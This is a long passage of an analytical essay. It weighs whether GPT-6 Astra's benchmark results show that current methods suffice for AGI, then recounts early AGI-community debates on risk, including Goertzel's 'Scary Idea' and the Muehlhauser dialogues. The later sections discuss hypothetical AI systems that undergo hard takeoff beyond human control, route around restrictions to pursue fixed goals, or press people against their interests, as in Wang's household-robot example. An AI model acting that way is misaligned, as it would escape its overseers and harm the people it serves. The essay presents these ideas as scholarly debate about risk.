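GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026, provides the strongest case that current methods suffice. Much of that case comes from ARC-AGI-3, a test from the ARC Prize Foundation. François Chollet, a machine learning researcher who has spoken at the AGI conference, designed the first test in the series to measure how well a system learns something new instead of how much it knows. In ARC-AGI-3, a system has to play unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, so it must explore, work out the goal, predict the effects of its actions, and plan.

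When the foundation launched the test in March 2026, every frontier model scored under 1%, as eWeek's *Every AI Model Fails This New Intelligence Test* reports. Six months later Astra scored either 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness, which is the software that connects the model to the game. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for different amounts of reasoning:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
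|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The standard harness is the same for every company's models, and it lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes for itself. The provider adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories to fit in the context window.

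With the adapter, Astra did almost equally well at every level of effort, so its trouble in the standard harness came mostly from losing track of what it had already worked out. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should manage with the standard harness, which is also the fairer way to compare companies. But people keep their memories while they play these games, so using the adapter is arguably the fairer way to compare Astra with people.

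The foundation had tested about 500 members of the public. Its baseline for each level was the median number of actions among those who completed it, which excludes everyone who gave up. At maximum effort with the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected models to need much more trial and error than people, and acknowledges that it was wrong.

It still does not claim that Astra is AGI. The games are deterministic and have fixed goals, which makes them much simpler than the real world. Mike Knoop, the foundation's co-founder, wrote that evidence for AGI was still lacking, according to The Next Web (2026). Toby Walsh, a professor of AI in Sydney, told Information Age that the test measures "fluid intelligence and adaptive efficiency", a specific part of human intelligence.

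Astra also improved at ordinary computer work. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports that Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, and took about 40 minutes per task. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% and took 75 minutes. On AutomationBench, which tests whether a model can carry out multi-step business processes, Astra scored only 41.4%.

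Some of the published scores deserve caution. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, reported that OpenAI changed several of them after the announcement. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, the company lowered its figure for how often Astra makes things up from 4.2% to 2.0%, then changed it back. An early draft had also given the ARC-AGI-3 score as 98.6% instead of 99.9%. Both scores are in ARC Prize's table, for different levels of effort, which makes that change less suspicious but means that OpenAI advertised the best of several runs. Live Science also reports that Astra did worse than its predecessor in independent tests of customer support, scientific programming and reasoning about long documents.

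### The claims of Brockman and Huang

At the launch, Brockman suggested people would look back on this period as the time AGI was created, perhaps with this model. He added in an interview, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train such models, then wrote that "AGI has arrived."

Neither man defined AGI or gave a test for it. Brockman replied to Huang that the AGI era was beginning "whether you view it as this model, the last one, or the next one", according to Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*. If AGI could begin with any of three models, his statement is about the general direction of progress rather than anything Astra was the first to do. Business Standard reports that OpenAI did not formally claim AGI in its launch materials.

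Huang had already said in March that AGI existed. When the podcaster Lex Fridman asked whether an AI could start a technology company and make it worth $1 billion, Huang answered that it could do so now, but that the company would not have to stay that valuable. In the same conversation he put the chance of 100,000 AI agents building Nvidia at zero. Fortune (2026) notes that his September post did not mention the billion-dollar test.

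Both men have a commercial interest in being believed. Their claims may still be true, but nobody can check them without a definition, so they add little to the benchmark results.

A better argument that generality is already here comes from Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, who told Musser in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that "we got AGI when we started to have language". Predicting the next word in any text requires grammar and much knowledge about the world, so a model that learns to do it can attempt an open-ended range of tasks. In his view, generality is separate from level of ability. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, and the first large language models were general even though they did most things badly.

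This fits Wang's reading of "general" as the ability to try any problem, but it does not establish human-level AI.

### The AAAI survey of 2025

In a survey published in March 2025, about 76% of the AI researchers who responded thought it unlikely or very unlikely that "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield AGI. The survey was part of an AAAI report on the future of AI research and had 475 respondents, mostly academics.

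People still cite the result, but it records opinions from before most of the relevant evidence existed. Developers had only begun to train models to reason, and neither ARC-AGI-3 nor FrontierMath Tier 4 existed. OpenAI now reports that Astra scores 97.6% on the latter, a set of research-level mathematics problems. The question was also ambiguous. Someone who took "current approaches" to mean larger text predictors could point out that the laboratories did have to add something.

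The later results don't refute the 76% either, because the 76% were judging whether scaling would yield AGI. Someone can accept every benchmark score since then and still think something essential is missing, and several well-known critics have said what they think it is.

### Learning that lasts

A language model's network normally stops changing once its developers finish training it. The model can use information in the text it is processing, but this doesn't change the network. Some products save notes about a user and add them to later conversations, which also leaves the network unchanged.

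Richard Sutton sees a basic fault in how large language models learn. His 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, which supporters of scaling often quote, argued that general methods using more computation beat methods built on human knowledge. But Sutton does not think language models follow its advice. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that they learn to imitate what people would say, while an animal learns from what happens when it acts. In his view, a model trained on text has no real goal and does not get unexpected results from the world that could correct it.

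Reinforcement learning on checked tasks answers part of this, because the model learns from the results of its own attempts. Astra also learned within each ARC-AGI-3 game by acting and observing the results. But the gap between the two harnesses shows how much its performance depended on other software to preserve what it had learned. The games are also short, whereas an employee learns a job over months and applies lessons from one task to the next without having to look them up. Longer notes and regular retraining might be enough, but a test in games cannot establish that.

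Joscha Bach, an AGI researcher who designed the MicroPsi architecture, objects to how much training large language models need. He told Musser that a truly intelligent system would be more compact than people and would have read far less, yet would learn and reason better. This is a reasonable standard for an elegant theory of intelligence, but it is a weaker objection to the claim that current methods can reach human-level AI, because a machine that learns inefficiently might still do everything a person can once trained.

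### World models and bodies

Yann LeCun's objection concerns world models, which predict how a situation will change and what an action would do to it. He thinks a system trained mainly on text cannot learn a good one. By his estimate, a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and has received some two million bytes a second through the eyes. That comes to

$$16{,}000\times 3{,}600\times 2{,}000{,}000\approx 10^{14}\text{ bytes},$$

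about as much as all the text used to train a large language model. LeCun wants to train systems on video and other sensory data instead, and to have them predict the important features of what comes next without predicting every pixel.

The calculation doesn't show how much of the visual data people receive is needed for intelligence. Most of what reaches the eye is nearly identical to what reached it a moment earlier, and people born blind develop normal intelligence.

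LeCun has also argued that language models cannot write long, correct answers because they produce one word at a time and their errors accumulate. If each word has a chance $e$ of taking the answer irreversibly off course, the chance that an answer of $n$ words stays correct is $(1-e)^n$. With $e=0.001$, that is 37% for 1,000 words and about 0.005% for 10,000. The arithmetic is right, but $e$ should include only mistakes that the model doesn't correct. If a model notices and corrects 99% of its mistakes, the chance for 10,000 words rises to about 90%. Reasoning models are trained to solve problems by checking their work and going back, and they now write long solutions that would almost certainly fail under LeCun's original assumption.

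Astra's play is also evidence against the strong form of his claim. ARC Prize found that Astra recorded the mechanics of each game as logical rules, in a compact notation it had invented. In a separate setup where it could run code, Astra built a world model during the game by writing programs to represent a maze, its guards and their patrols, and another program to compare its predictions with what happened. But a small grid with exact rules is easy to describe in symbols. Predicting how a towel will fold, or whether a child is about to run into the road, may be very different.

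Researchers who favour hybrid systems can also claim some credit. A neural network that writes a search program and then runs it does part of its work with symbols, as Marcus and Goertzel have long recommended. But nobody had to design the symbolic part by hand, as researchers do in most of the AGI community's hybrid projects.

A simpler objection is that language models have no bodies. In 1970 Marvin Minsky, one of AI's founders, expected that machines would soon be able to read Shakespeare and grease a car, according to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* Language models can discuss Shakespeare, but they need a robot to grease a car, and robots still struggle in unfamiliar places. This is a serious gap if AGI has to do most paid work. But Legg's definition only requires AGI to do what people can do by thinking, so a system would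 not need a body unless it needed one to learn to think.

### Benchmark scores and flexibility

Marcus now objects more to how people interpret benchmark scores than to any single missing ability. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus's *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* argues that people mistake high scores, which developers can often game, for flexibility in the real world. A test like ARC-AGI-3 partly answers this objection, because its games are new to the player and the foundation keeps the ones it uses for scoring private. The answer is incomplete because all the games have the same general format.

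After Huang's post, Marcus said that Astra could do only one or two of ten tasks he had listed with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, for a bet about what AI would be able to do by the end of 2027. The tasks include following the plot of a new film, learning almost any new video game within hours, and writing 10,000 lines of code without bugs. Marcus and Brundage agreed that a system that does eight of the ten would provide strong evidence of general intelligence.

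Three of the ten tasks on the list are to write books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, write screenplays worthy of an Oscar, and make a Nobel-calibre discovery. A system that did the other seven could reach eight only by doing something that almost no human can. Failing the list is therefore weak evidence that a machine is below the human level, but it is better evidence against Huang, who implied that no further tests were needed.

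Goertzel's position has the same difficulty. In the May 2026 announcement of AGI-26, he said that "serious AGI researchers understand" that scaling language models will not reach the full human level. He gave no argument there, and his wording defines anyone who disagrees as unserious. He has since used Astra, and told Musser that it only does faster what he could do himself, and that it lacks a creative spark. The first remark is not an objection to human-level AI, which does not have to exceed people. The second could be a strong objection if he named something creative that ordinary people do and Astra cannot.

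### Is learning human-level intelligence intractable?

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), Iris van Rooij and colleagues claim to prove mathematically that no machine learning method can produce human-like intelligence in a practical amount of time. If the proof is correct, all these test results are irrelevant. They argue that finding the right program by learning from data is too hard, though they do not deny that the mind is computable.

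They imagine an engineer who has ideal conditions. She can use any learning method and can collect as many error-free examples of human behaviour as she likes. Within a reasonable time, she has to produce a program of limited size that behaves as a person might, and it only has to do so slightly more often than chance. The proof then has three steps:

1. There is a known problem in which someone receives examples and has to decide whether some small program fits them perfectly or whether every small program does little better than guessing.
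2. This problem is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for solving it would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems that experts believe have none.
3. If the engineer had a fast method for her task, she could use it to solve this problem. So, unless the experts are wrong, she has no such method.

They conclude that as situations become more complex, the time needed grows far faster than the complexity. A situation described by 300 yes-or-no facts has $2^{300}$ possible forms, about $10^{90}$, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. They call systems that look human-like in the meantime "decoys".

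Michael Guerzhoy replied the same year in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning Is Intractable*. He found that the proof depends on an unjustified assumption about the examples. In the third step, the engineer's method has to work on *any* pattern of behaviour, including patterns constructed to be as hard to learn as possible. Human behaviour is one highly structured pattern, and the proof does not show that it is among the hard ones. A repaired proof would have to define "human-like" precisely and take into account that some patterns are easier than others for any given learning method.

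Guerzhoy's reply seems decisive against the theorem as a proof about people. Computer scientists showed decades ago that training even a three-unit neural network is NP-hard in the worst case, and engineers can now train networks with billions of connections because the data they care about are not the worst case. Van Rooij and colleagues could still be right that useful behaviour on tests is a poor guide to how human-like a system is. But they would have to argue that from evidence, and the theorem is no reason to discount Astra's results in advance.

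### The AGI Society's evaluation

The community responded to Brockman and Huang on 10 September 2026 in the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). The society started from the position that there is no generally accepted empirical test for AGI, and compared Astra's published results with tests that researchers had proposed over many years.

Many of the tests come from a survey presented at the AGI conference in 2020:

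- Turing's imitation game
- the Lovelace test, in which a system must produce something its designers cannot account for
- psychometric tests, which psychologists designed for people
- Wozniak's coffee test
- the robot student test, which requires a machine to attend university and earn a degree
- Nilsson's employment test, in which a machine has to do jobs that people do for pay

The society added newer tests of AI agents and of how long a task they can complete, along with the Marcus–Brundage list. It also included work on robots, automated scientific discovery and self-driving cars, as well as a test by José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe that applies the idea behind the Legg–Hutter measure to many generated environments.

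Its comparison table lists what each test evaluates and Astra's result. For the imitation game and the Lovelace test, the result listed is "Prior GPT evidence", which comes from OpenAI's earlier models, not from Astra. The Lovelace test may also be too easy for any large neural network, because designers cannot explain in detail most of what such a network produces.

The society credits Astra with results across several proposed dimensions of intelligence, but says that nobody has directly evaluated it on others. It also warns against adding up the achievements of different systems. Shortly after the launch, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for fluids. A more capable internal model had produced the proof, and Astra only helped to formalise and verify it. Kotseruba and Tsotsos had the same difficulty with cognitive architectures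 when they credited a framework with what many separate agents had done.

Many members of the AGI Society are building systems that compete with language models, so the society is not neutral. But it tested Astra fairly. It used tests that researchers had proposed before the model existed, and it reported both the higher and the lower ARC-AGI-3 scores.

### How the answer changes with the definition

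Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Very roughly, his 2019 formula averages the following over many tasks:

$$\frac{\text{skill reached}\times\text{difficulty of generalising}}{\text{prior knowledge}+\text{experience}}.$$

By this measure, a student who passes an exam after a week of study is more intelligent than one who needs a year to pass the same exam. ARC Prize therefore defines AGI as the ability to learn any human skill as efficiently as people do.

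Astra has reached human efficiency, measured by the number of actions it needed in each game. But the definition covers *any* skill, and the games sample only a few. The result also depends on what the denominator includes. ARC Prize counts the actions a player takes after a game begins. A person brings a lifetime of experience to the game, but Astra was trained on far more text than anyone could read. If the relevant part of that training counts as prior knowledge, Astra's efficiency is much lower. This is Bach's objection in mathematical form. Nobody knows how to measure how much of the training was relevant to a new game.

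In March 2026 Legg and other researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a different standard. Their framework, as Kahn describes it, divides cognition into ten faculties, including perception, memory, learning, attention and social cognition. To meet the standard, a system would have to do as well in all ten as the median person in a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. The researchers found that current models were "jagged", far above most people in some faculties and below average in others, such as learning from experience and long-term memory.

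*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and his colleagues, had also used ten areas but combined them into one score. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, with long-term memory storage among the worst areas. A model that was perfect in nine areas and had no lasting memory would score 90% on an equally weighted average, but it would fail under DeepMind's rule because strength in the other nine areas could not make up for the missing one.

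DeepMind's rule is closer to what most people mean by human-level intelligence, because someone who could never form a new memory would struggle in most jobs. It is also harder to apply, because existing tests were weakest for five of the ten faculties. The researchers offered $200,000 in prizes for better tests. Astra's scores in games and mathematics cannot substitute for them.

Large language models do not yet show that current methods suffice for artificial general intelligence as OpenAI's charter defines it, which requires outperforming people at most economically valuable work. A model that completes 41.4% of a set of automated business processes has not been shown to do this, even if physical jobs are left out.

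Large language models are stronger evidence that known methods suffice than any of the AGI community's own designs, but they are not proof. The most persistent gap is in learning new things and retaining them. The people who said the methods were already known will have been largely right if developers close this gap with longer context, saved notes and more reinforcement learning. If closing it requires a new way for a network to keep learning without losing what it knows, then the known methods lacked an essential idea.

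## How did AGI researchers come to discuss risk?

Many in the AGI community expected human-level AI in their own lifetimes, often from systems they were building themselves, so they argued early about whether it would be dangerous. Gubrud had raised the subject in the 1997 paper that first used the term "artificial general intelligence", and the 2006 workshop ended with a panel on "responsible AGI".

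People can take the risk seriously without sharing the community's optimism. Müller (2014), in *Risks of general artificial intelligence*, compares it to boarding a plane, where a 3% chance of a crash is enough to make you get off. But he adds that the question becomes more urgent if AGI researchers have a real chance of succeeding within decades.

Researchers who thought AGI was likely within the century disagreed about how dangerous it would be. Yudkowsky and Legg came to see it as one of the century's greatest dangers, while Goertzel and Wang wanted to continue developing it. The two pairs were thinking about different kinds of systems. Yudkowsky and Legg reasoned about agents that, like AIXI, pursue a fixed goal as effectively as possible. Goertzel and Wang were designing systems that would learn from people and the world, and they expected the goals of those systems to change as they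 learned.

### Yudkowsky and the Singularity Institute

Eliezer Yudkowsky helped found the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000. It became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. The institute's original aim was to create a self-improving AI as quickly as possible, but Yudkowsky soon decided that speed was not enough. His *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) describes the design features a benevolent AI would need and how its psychology would probably differ from a person's.

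In the essay *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Eliezer Yudkowsky recalls looking back in late 2002 at AI designs he had proposed in 1997 and realising what they would have done. He also recalls persuading another would-be AI builder, who admired evolutionary algorithms, that choosing the right fitness measure would not make an AI friendly.

Yudkowsky's chapter "Levels of Organization in General Intelligence", in the first AGI book, dates from the same period. Most of its more than 100 pages present a theory of how to build a mind in layers, from program code up to deliberate thought. The last part discusses an AI that improves its own design. Yudkowsky therefore entered the field as a designer of AGI, and he worried about AGI partly because he expected a design of this kind to work.

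Much of the early argument took place on mailing lists that the two groups shared. Bill Hibbard, a scientist at the University of Wisconsin, proposed in 2001 that designers make superintelligent machines recognise and value expressions of human happiness. Yudkowsky objected that such a machine might fill the universe with tiny pictures of smiling faces. Hibbard complained about this treatment. In June 2006, two weeks after the Bethesda workshop ended, Yudkowsky replied in an email, *Re: Two draft papers* (Yudkowsky, 2006), that many AI researchers had made similar mistakes but Hibbard had published his. He sent the email to SL4, a futurist list, and copied it to the AGI list and two transhumanist lists.

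The institute had proposed that an AI should act on what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought further. In *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, Hibbard (2005) welcomed this as clearer than the institute's earlier guidelines, but thought it still neglected politics. He correctly predicted that wealthy organisations would own the computers running the most powerful AIs. He expected these computers to cost $5 billion and the breakthrough ideas to come from individual researchers, so he wanted a government agency to monitor development.

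### Money and a job title

In 2008 the Singularity Institute and Goertzel's company, Novamente, provided the first funding for OpenCog. Goertzel became the institute's "Director of Research". He later explained that OpenCog was the only research he directed at the Singularity Institute, and that other people ran the rest. His explanation appeared in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, an October 2010 essay also published on the site of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies.

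The link weakened when Michael Vassar replaced Tyler Emerson as the institute's leader. Once OpenCog was no longer part of the institute's focus, Goertzel gave up the title but stayed on as an adviser. An interview on Phys.org, *Dr. Ben Goertzel on Artificial General Intelligence, Transhumanism and Open Source* (2011), still listed him as an adviser eight months after his essay attacking the institute's central belief.

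There were other financial ties. Legg won a $10,000 prize from the institute's Canadian branch. Peter Thiel, one of the institute's main donors, became an early investor in DeepMind.

### Legg's warnings

*Machine super intelligence*, Legg's doctoral thesis (2008), is mostly about the mathematics of AIXI but ends with a discussion of the wider implications of superintelligent machines. On 31 October 2009, Legg gave a talk on the subject to about 50 people in London. His last slide was titled "A vision of the early 2020's: the Halloween Scenario" (Wood, 2009, *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's*).

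Legg put his views more plainly in answers to Alexander Kruel, who began LessWrong's *Interview series on risks from AI* in 2011. Kruel asked how likely human extinction was if people built AI badly. Legg said that if that meant extinction within about a year of human-level AI, the chance was "maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and that nobody had a good estimate. He called AI his number one risk for the century, with an engineered pathogen a close second.

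But Legg did not think researchers could solve safety first and build AGI afterwards. He called this a chicken-and-egg problem, because researchers did not agree on what intelligence was or how a human-level AI would work, and it is hard to make something safe without knowing what it is. He thought some theoretical questions were worth studying in advance, but abstract analysis would be "very shaky" without a concrete understanding of AGI. Goertzel and Wang used much the same argument against the Singularity Institute, but a person could accept it and still be alarmed about AGI.

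### The "Scary Idea"

By 2010 Goertzel was getting hostile comments whenever he wrote about OpenCog. Several people told him that building an AGI without a proof of its friendliness amounted to killing everyone, and one compared it to the Holocaust. He called the belief behind these comments the Scary Idea, which is that anyone who develops advanced AGI without a provably safe design, or something close to one, is highly likely to cause human extinction.

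He could not find a clear argument for it anywhere, so he put one together from conversations and online material. It has four premises:

1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would very probably not be friendly to people.
2. Human values are complex and fragile, so an AGI with roughly human values might soon drift into having little respect for them.
3. Once an AGI is intelligent enough, it is fairly likely to go through a "hard takeoff", improving itself so much and so fast that people have little hope of stopping it.
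4. Unless the AGI was provably friendly at the start, a hard takeoff will very probably produce one that does not respect people's right to exist.

Goertzel agreed that the conclusion follows if the premises are true. He found the premise about random minds plausible, but later called it irrelevant because nobody proposes to build a random mind. He wanted to give an AGI friendly-looking goals and a roughly human-like design, then raise it with care among people. Müller points out that Yudkowsky himself has warned against claims about "all possible minds". To be useful, the premise needs a further argument that designers who aim for friendliness will fail to achieve it, which the claim about fragile values is meant to supply.

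Goertzel doubted that claim too. He considers human values robust because they have changed a great deal over time and take many forms today. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because those values always belonged to human beings with the same bodies and much the same needs, which a machine would not share.

He accepted that a hard takeoff could happen but thought it very unlikely before an AGI had obviously reached the level of a highly intelligent person. He also expected progress to that level to be fairly gradual. This matters because gradual progress lets researchers study early systems and correct their mistakes. They may not be able to correct even the first serious mistake if a modest system can suddenly make itself far more capable.

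Goertzel replied to the fourth premise that he had no strong sense of the probability. That is enough to reject "highly likely", but it isn't reassuring. If a hard takeoff had a 50% chance of happening, and then a 50% chance of ending in disaster, the overall risk would be 25%, about eight times the risk that would make Müller leave the plane. Goertzel accepted that AGI could wipe out humanity in the worst case, but he objected to people who claimed to know that it would.

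### Proof or experiment

Goertzel's essay also argued that provably safe AGI is probably impossible, which would leave the institute demanding something that nobody could deliver. He gave three reasons:

- A proof about a physical machine depends on the laws of physics, and scientists sometimes revise those.
- Nobody knows how to turn "safe" or "friendly" into a goal precise enough for a proof.
- Any system that is highly intelligent on realistic computing power will probably be unpredictable to some degree.

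The point about precision is the most damaging, because even a perfect proof would give no protection if it were about the wrong goal. The point about physics is too broad, since it would count equally against the calculations used to design any bridge.

His alternative was for researchers to build early AGIs, such as artificial toddlers, robot maids and video game characters, study their ethics as well as their intelligence, and develop a theory from the results. Humanity could then decide whether to go on, to pause, or to build an "AGI Nanny" to watch over dangerous technology. He worried more about malicious people getting hold of the early systems than about the systems themselves.

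He also pointed out that many people die every day of diseases that an AGI might help to cure, and suggested that anyone who avoids building a beneficial AGI is "killing my grandma". This argument depends on the AGI being beneficial, which the two sides disagreed about.

### Muehlhauser's reply to Goertzel

Luke Muehlhauser joined the Singularity Institute in September 2011 and became its executive director. In early 2012 he debated Goertzel in writing. They agreed that AGI was likely that century, that it could destroy humanity or be the best thing ever to happen to it, and that a good result would take careful effort. According to *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI* (Muehlhauser and Hibbard, 2012), Wang accepted the same points.

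In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (2012), Goertzel asked the institute to give up the Scary Idea, argue for it rigorously, or admit that it was an intuition. Muehlhauser, who headed the institute, conceded that the view was common there and that nobody had published a clear, formal argument for it that satisfied him. He promised to write up the case for whatever he still believed after working it through, and Goertzel thanked him for the concession.

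Muehlhauser relied on a recent paper by Bostrom rather than trying to defend the argument about random minds. In the paper, Bostrom claims that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. He also develops an earlier argument by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, claiming that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue some of the same intermediate goals.

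Goertzel tested the claim about final goals by imagining a superintelligence that wants to reshape every molecule in the universe into an image of Mickey Mouse. He thought this a stupid goal, and doubted that a highly intelligent system would keep it while interacting with the world and revising its aims. Muehlhauser replied that the goal is stupid only by human standards, and that a machine with this goal would have a reason to keep it, because changing it would lead to fewer Mickey Mouse shapes. Goertzel admitted he had no rigorous argument, but said Muehlhauser had none either for thinking such a machine could exist.

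Muehlhauser and Goertzel continued their discussion in *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2* (2012). Goertzel said that what is possible in principle doesn't matter much, and proposed that intelligence and goals are "highly and subtly interdependent" in practice. He thought that a superintelligence told only to calculate the digits of pi would probably end up doing something less idiotic. A reader answered that plenty of intelligent people already devote themselves to pi, but those people also have families and other interests, so they are poor evidence that a mind with only one goal would not develop others.

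Goertzel's argument about intermediate goals was stronger. Bostrom had argued that such goals would help achieve a "wide range" of final goals, and Goertzel pointed out that this range need not include the goals that careful engineers would choose. Muehlhauser answered that an intelligent system makes plans instead of following fixed rules, so it would find ways around any restriction that stopped it from achieving its goal. That is a good reason to distrust added restrictions, but it doesn't show that the goal itself would be bad. To support that claim, Muehlhauser went back to the argument that human values are complex, fragile and poorly understood.

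Goertzel doubted that people could usefully describe a superintelligence as pursuing goals. He compared this to a dog seeing its owner as an "eating and mating power", which is accurate but leaves out most of what the owner does. If he is right, arguments that predict a superintelligence's behavior from its goals are much weaker, and he also has much less reason to be confident that it would be kind.

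He concluded that both sides had strong intuitions and weak arguments. The institute could show only that a superhuman AGI might plausibly kill everyone, and he could show only that OpenCog might reach human level and might be benevolent if people raised it well. He added that in a democracy a rough intuition is often enough to start a project, while stopping someone else's takes an ironclad argument or a lot of hysteria. This describes politics accurately, but it is a poor justification for a project that might endanger everyone, because the people at risk have not agreed to rely on the builder's intuition.

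### Wang on educating an AGI

In a discussion with Wang in April 2012, Muehlhauser proposed speeding up safety research and slowing down capabilities research, so that the first superhuman AGI would be safe. Wang (2012) replied that nobody had the evidence to ask others to slow down, and that banning research because of imaginary risks does at least as much damage as risky research. He also said that most AGI researchers did not accept Yudkowsky's approach and had not bothered to criticise it.

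His main objection came from his theory of intelligence. Designers can choose the goals that an adaptive system starts with, but the system derives further goals from its beliefs, which depend on its experience. For example, a household robot that starts with the goal of keeping its owner healthy might learn that exercise helps and adopt the goal of getting her to exercise. If this goal becomes strong enough, the robot may keep pressing her to run after she has injured her knee, which conflicts with the goal its designers gave it.

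Wang concluded that a friendly AI would be "mainly the result of proper education, not proper design". He compared demanding a safe design to demanding that parents have only babies who will never become criminals. He argued that even fixed goals would not guarantee safety, because a system with limited knowledge can do harm through ignorance, and that people have never agreed on what the goals should be.

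Muehlhauser accepted that an AGI would revise its intermediate goals but argued that it would protect its final ones, as in the Mickey Mouse case. If a superintelligent machine's only final goal were to finish *Super Mario Bros.* within 30 minutes, people could confidently predict that it would succeed, though not how.

Muehlhauser and Wang were partly describing different machines. Muehlhauser's argument applies to a system with a permanent final goal that everything else serves. In the systems Wang described, a derived goal can come to outweigh the original, so the argument does not apply in the same way. Wang also said that the kind of AGI the institute feared would never be built. He could not guarantee that, because other researchers could build systems unlike his.

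Wang's analogy with children also has two weaknesses. Parents can educate a child partly because the child inherits human emotions and needs, but he says an AGI's body, motives and experience need not be human-like. A child who turns out badly can do only limited harm.

Muehlhauser asked whether "more research on all related topics" would also improve safety from H5N1 bird flu, and whether scientists should therefore try to make the virus deadlier. Wang did not address the comparison in his next message. He argued that nobody could work out how to educate an AGI before knowing how it works, and that researchers would learn most of this from "baby AGIs". Muehlhauser replied that some problems did not have to wait, such as finding out what people actually want.

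In 2012 Wang only opposed a slowdown, but in his online introduction, last revised in February 2026, he calls for faster research for the sake of safety. He also writes there that some widespread fears of AGI rest on misconceptions. The advice to learn from working systems has held up well, since much of today's safety research consists of experiments on language models. But Wang also argued in 2012 that no design can guarantee safety, which makes safety an odd reason to speed up research.

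### Oxford, December 2012

Later that year the discussion moved from blogs to a university. The Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's research centre at Oxford, organised AGI-Impacts, a conference on the impacts and risks of AGI, at St Anne's College on 10 and 11 December. AGI-12 took place there just before it. Müller, who ran the academic side with Bostrom, says that the AGI community initiated the connection and that the vast majority of the roughly 150 people at AGI-12 also attended AGI-Impacts.

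PhilEvents' *5th Conference on Artificial General Intelligence (AGI-12)* had promised AGI researchers free admission to a meeting on AI risk, so their attendance is better evidence of curiosity than of alarm. Still, the community would not have arranged the meeting if it had wanted to avoid the subject. The AGI researchers whom Müller and Bostrom polled at the time were also more worried than the most-cited AI authors.

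The difference in tone was still there in the University of Oxford's press release, *Conference to examine dangers of artificial intelligence*. Bostrom said that researchers could not leave safety and ethics until later "as mere afterthoughts". Goertzel, speaking for the AGI conference, said it was exciting to work towards machines that can think for themselves, and did not mention danger.

The call for papers, *AGI Impacts conference in Oxford in December* (2012), invited papers on how to predict the effects of AGI and whether researchers could develop realistic methods of controlling it. The Singularity Institute offered $1,000 for the best paper on AGI safety. According to Müller, the organisers accepted 11 of 39 submissions, and so many dealt with risk that he dropped "impacts" from the title of the journal issue that followed. Goertzel and his colleague Potapov both contributed proposals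 for making AGI safer.

Müller acknowledged that nobody knew what form AGI would take, and he warned that the research could end up looking more like theological speculation than science. He also questioned, much as Goertzel had that spring, whether a superintelligence would have to be an agent with goals.

### After Bostrom's *Superintelligence*

Outside these circles, AI researchers could still dismiss the whole subject. In January 2013 the philosopher Huw Price wrote in the New York Times that the dangers of AI deserved study. Dechter (2013), in *Is AI scary?*, replied that he was "not remotely worried" and mentioned spending many months toiling over his own AI algorithm. His experience is good evidence that AI was hard in 2013, but weak evidence about how hard it would be in later decades.

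By 2013, others were starting to listen to warnings about AI risk. That October, MIRI's leaders discussed their strategy with the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt; Holden Karnofsky, who later ran one of the largest funders of AI safety research; and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic. Open Philanthropy (2013) published a record of the conversation. A few months later, Google bought DeepMind for a reported $400 million, and *Superintelligence FAQ* says DeepMind made the sale conditional on an AI ethics board.

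Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in 2014 and reached far more people than any of this earlier work. Brundage (2015), who had contributed a paper to AGI-Impacts, reviewed it for the journal *Futures* and described its three parts, which cover how superintelligence might arise, why it would be dangerous, and what people could do about it. Bostrom argued that an existential catastrophe is a plausible default outcome of creating a superintelligence. In 2010 Goertzel had named him among the thinkers who rejected the Scary Idea. "Plausible" is weaker than the Scary Idea's "highly likely", but after the book Goertzel could no longer count Bostrom as an ally.

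That August, Elon Musk recommended the book and called AI potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In December, the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full AI could end the human race. The Future of Life Institute, a new organisation concerned with such risks, published an open letter in January 2015 calling for research to keep AI beneficial. DeepMind's three founders signed it, as did Dietterich, by then president of AAAI. Musk gave the institute $10 million for the research, compared with the $1,000 prize offered in Oxford two years earlier.

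The debate also spread to other fields. In March 2016, the economics site Econlib published a reply to the argument that a machine built to make paperclips might use people as raw material. The writer agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice", but found some other claims too full of jargon to judge.

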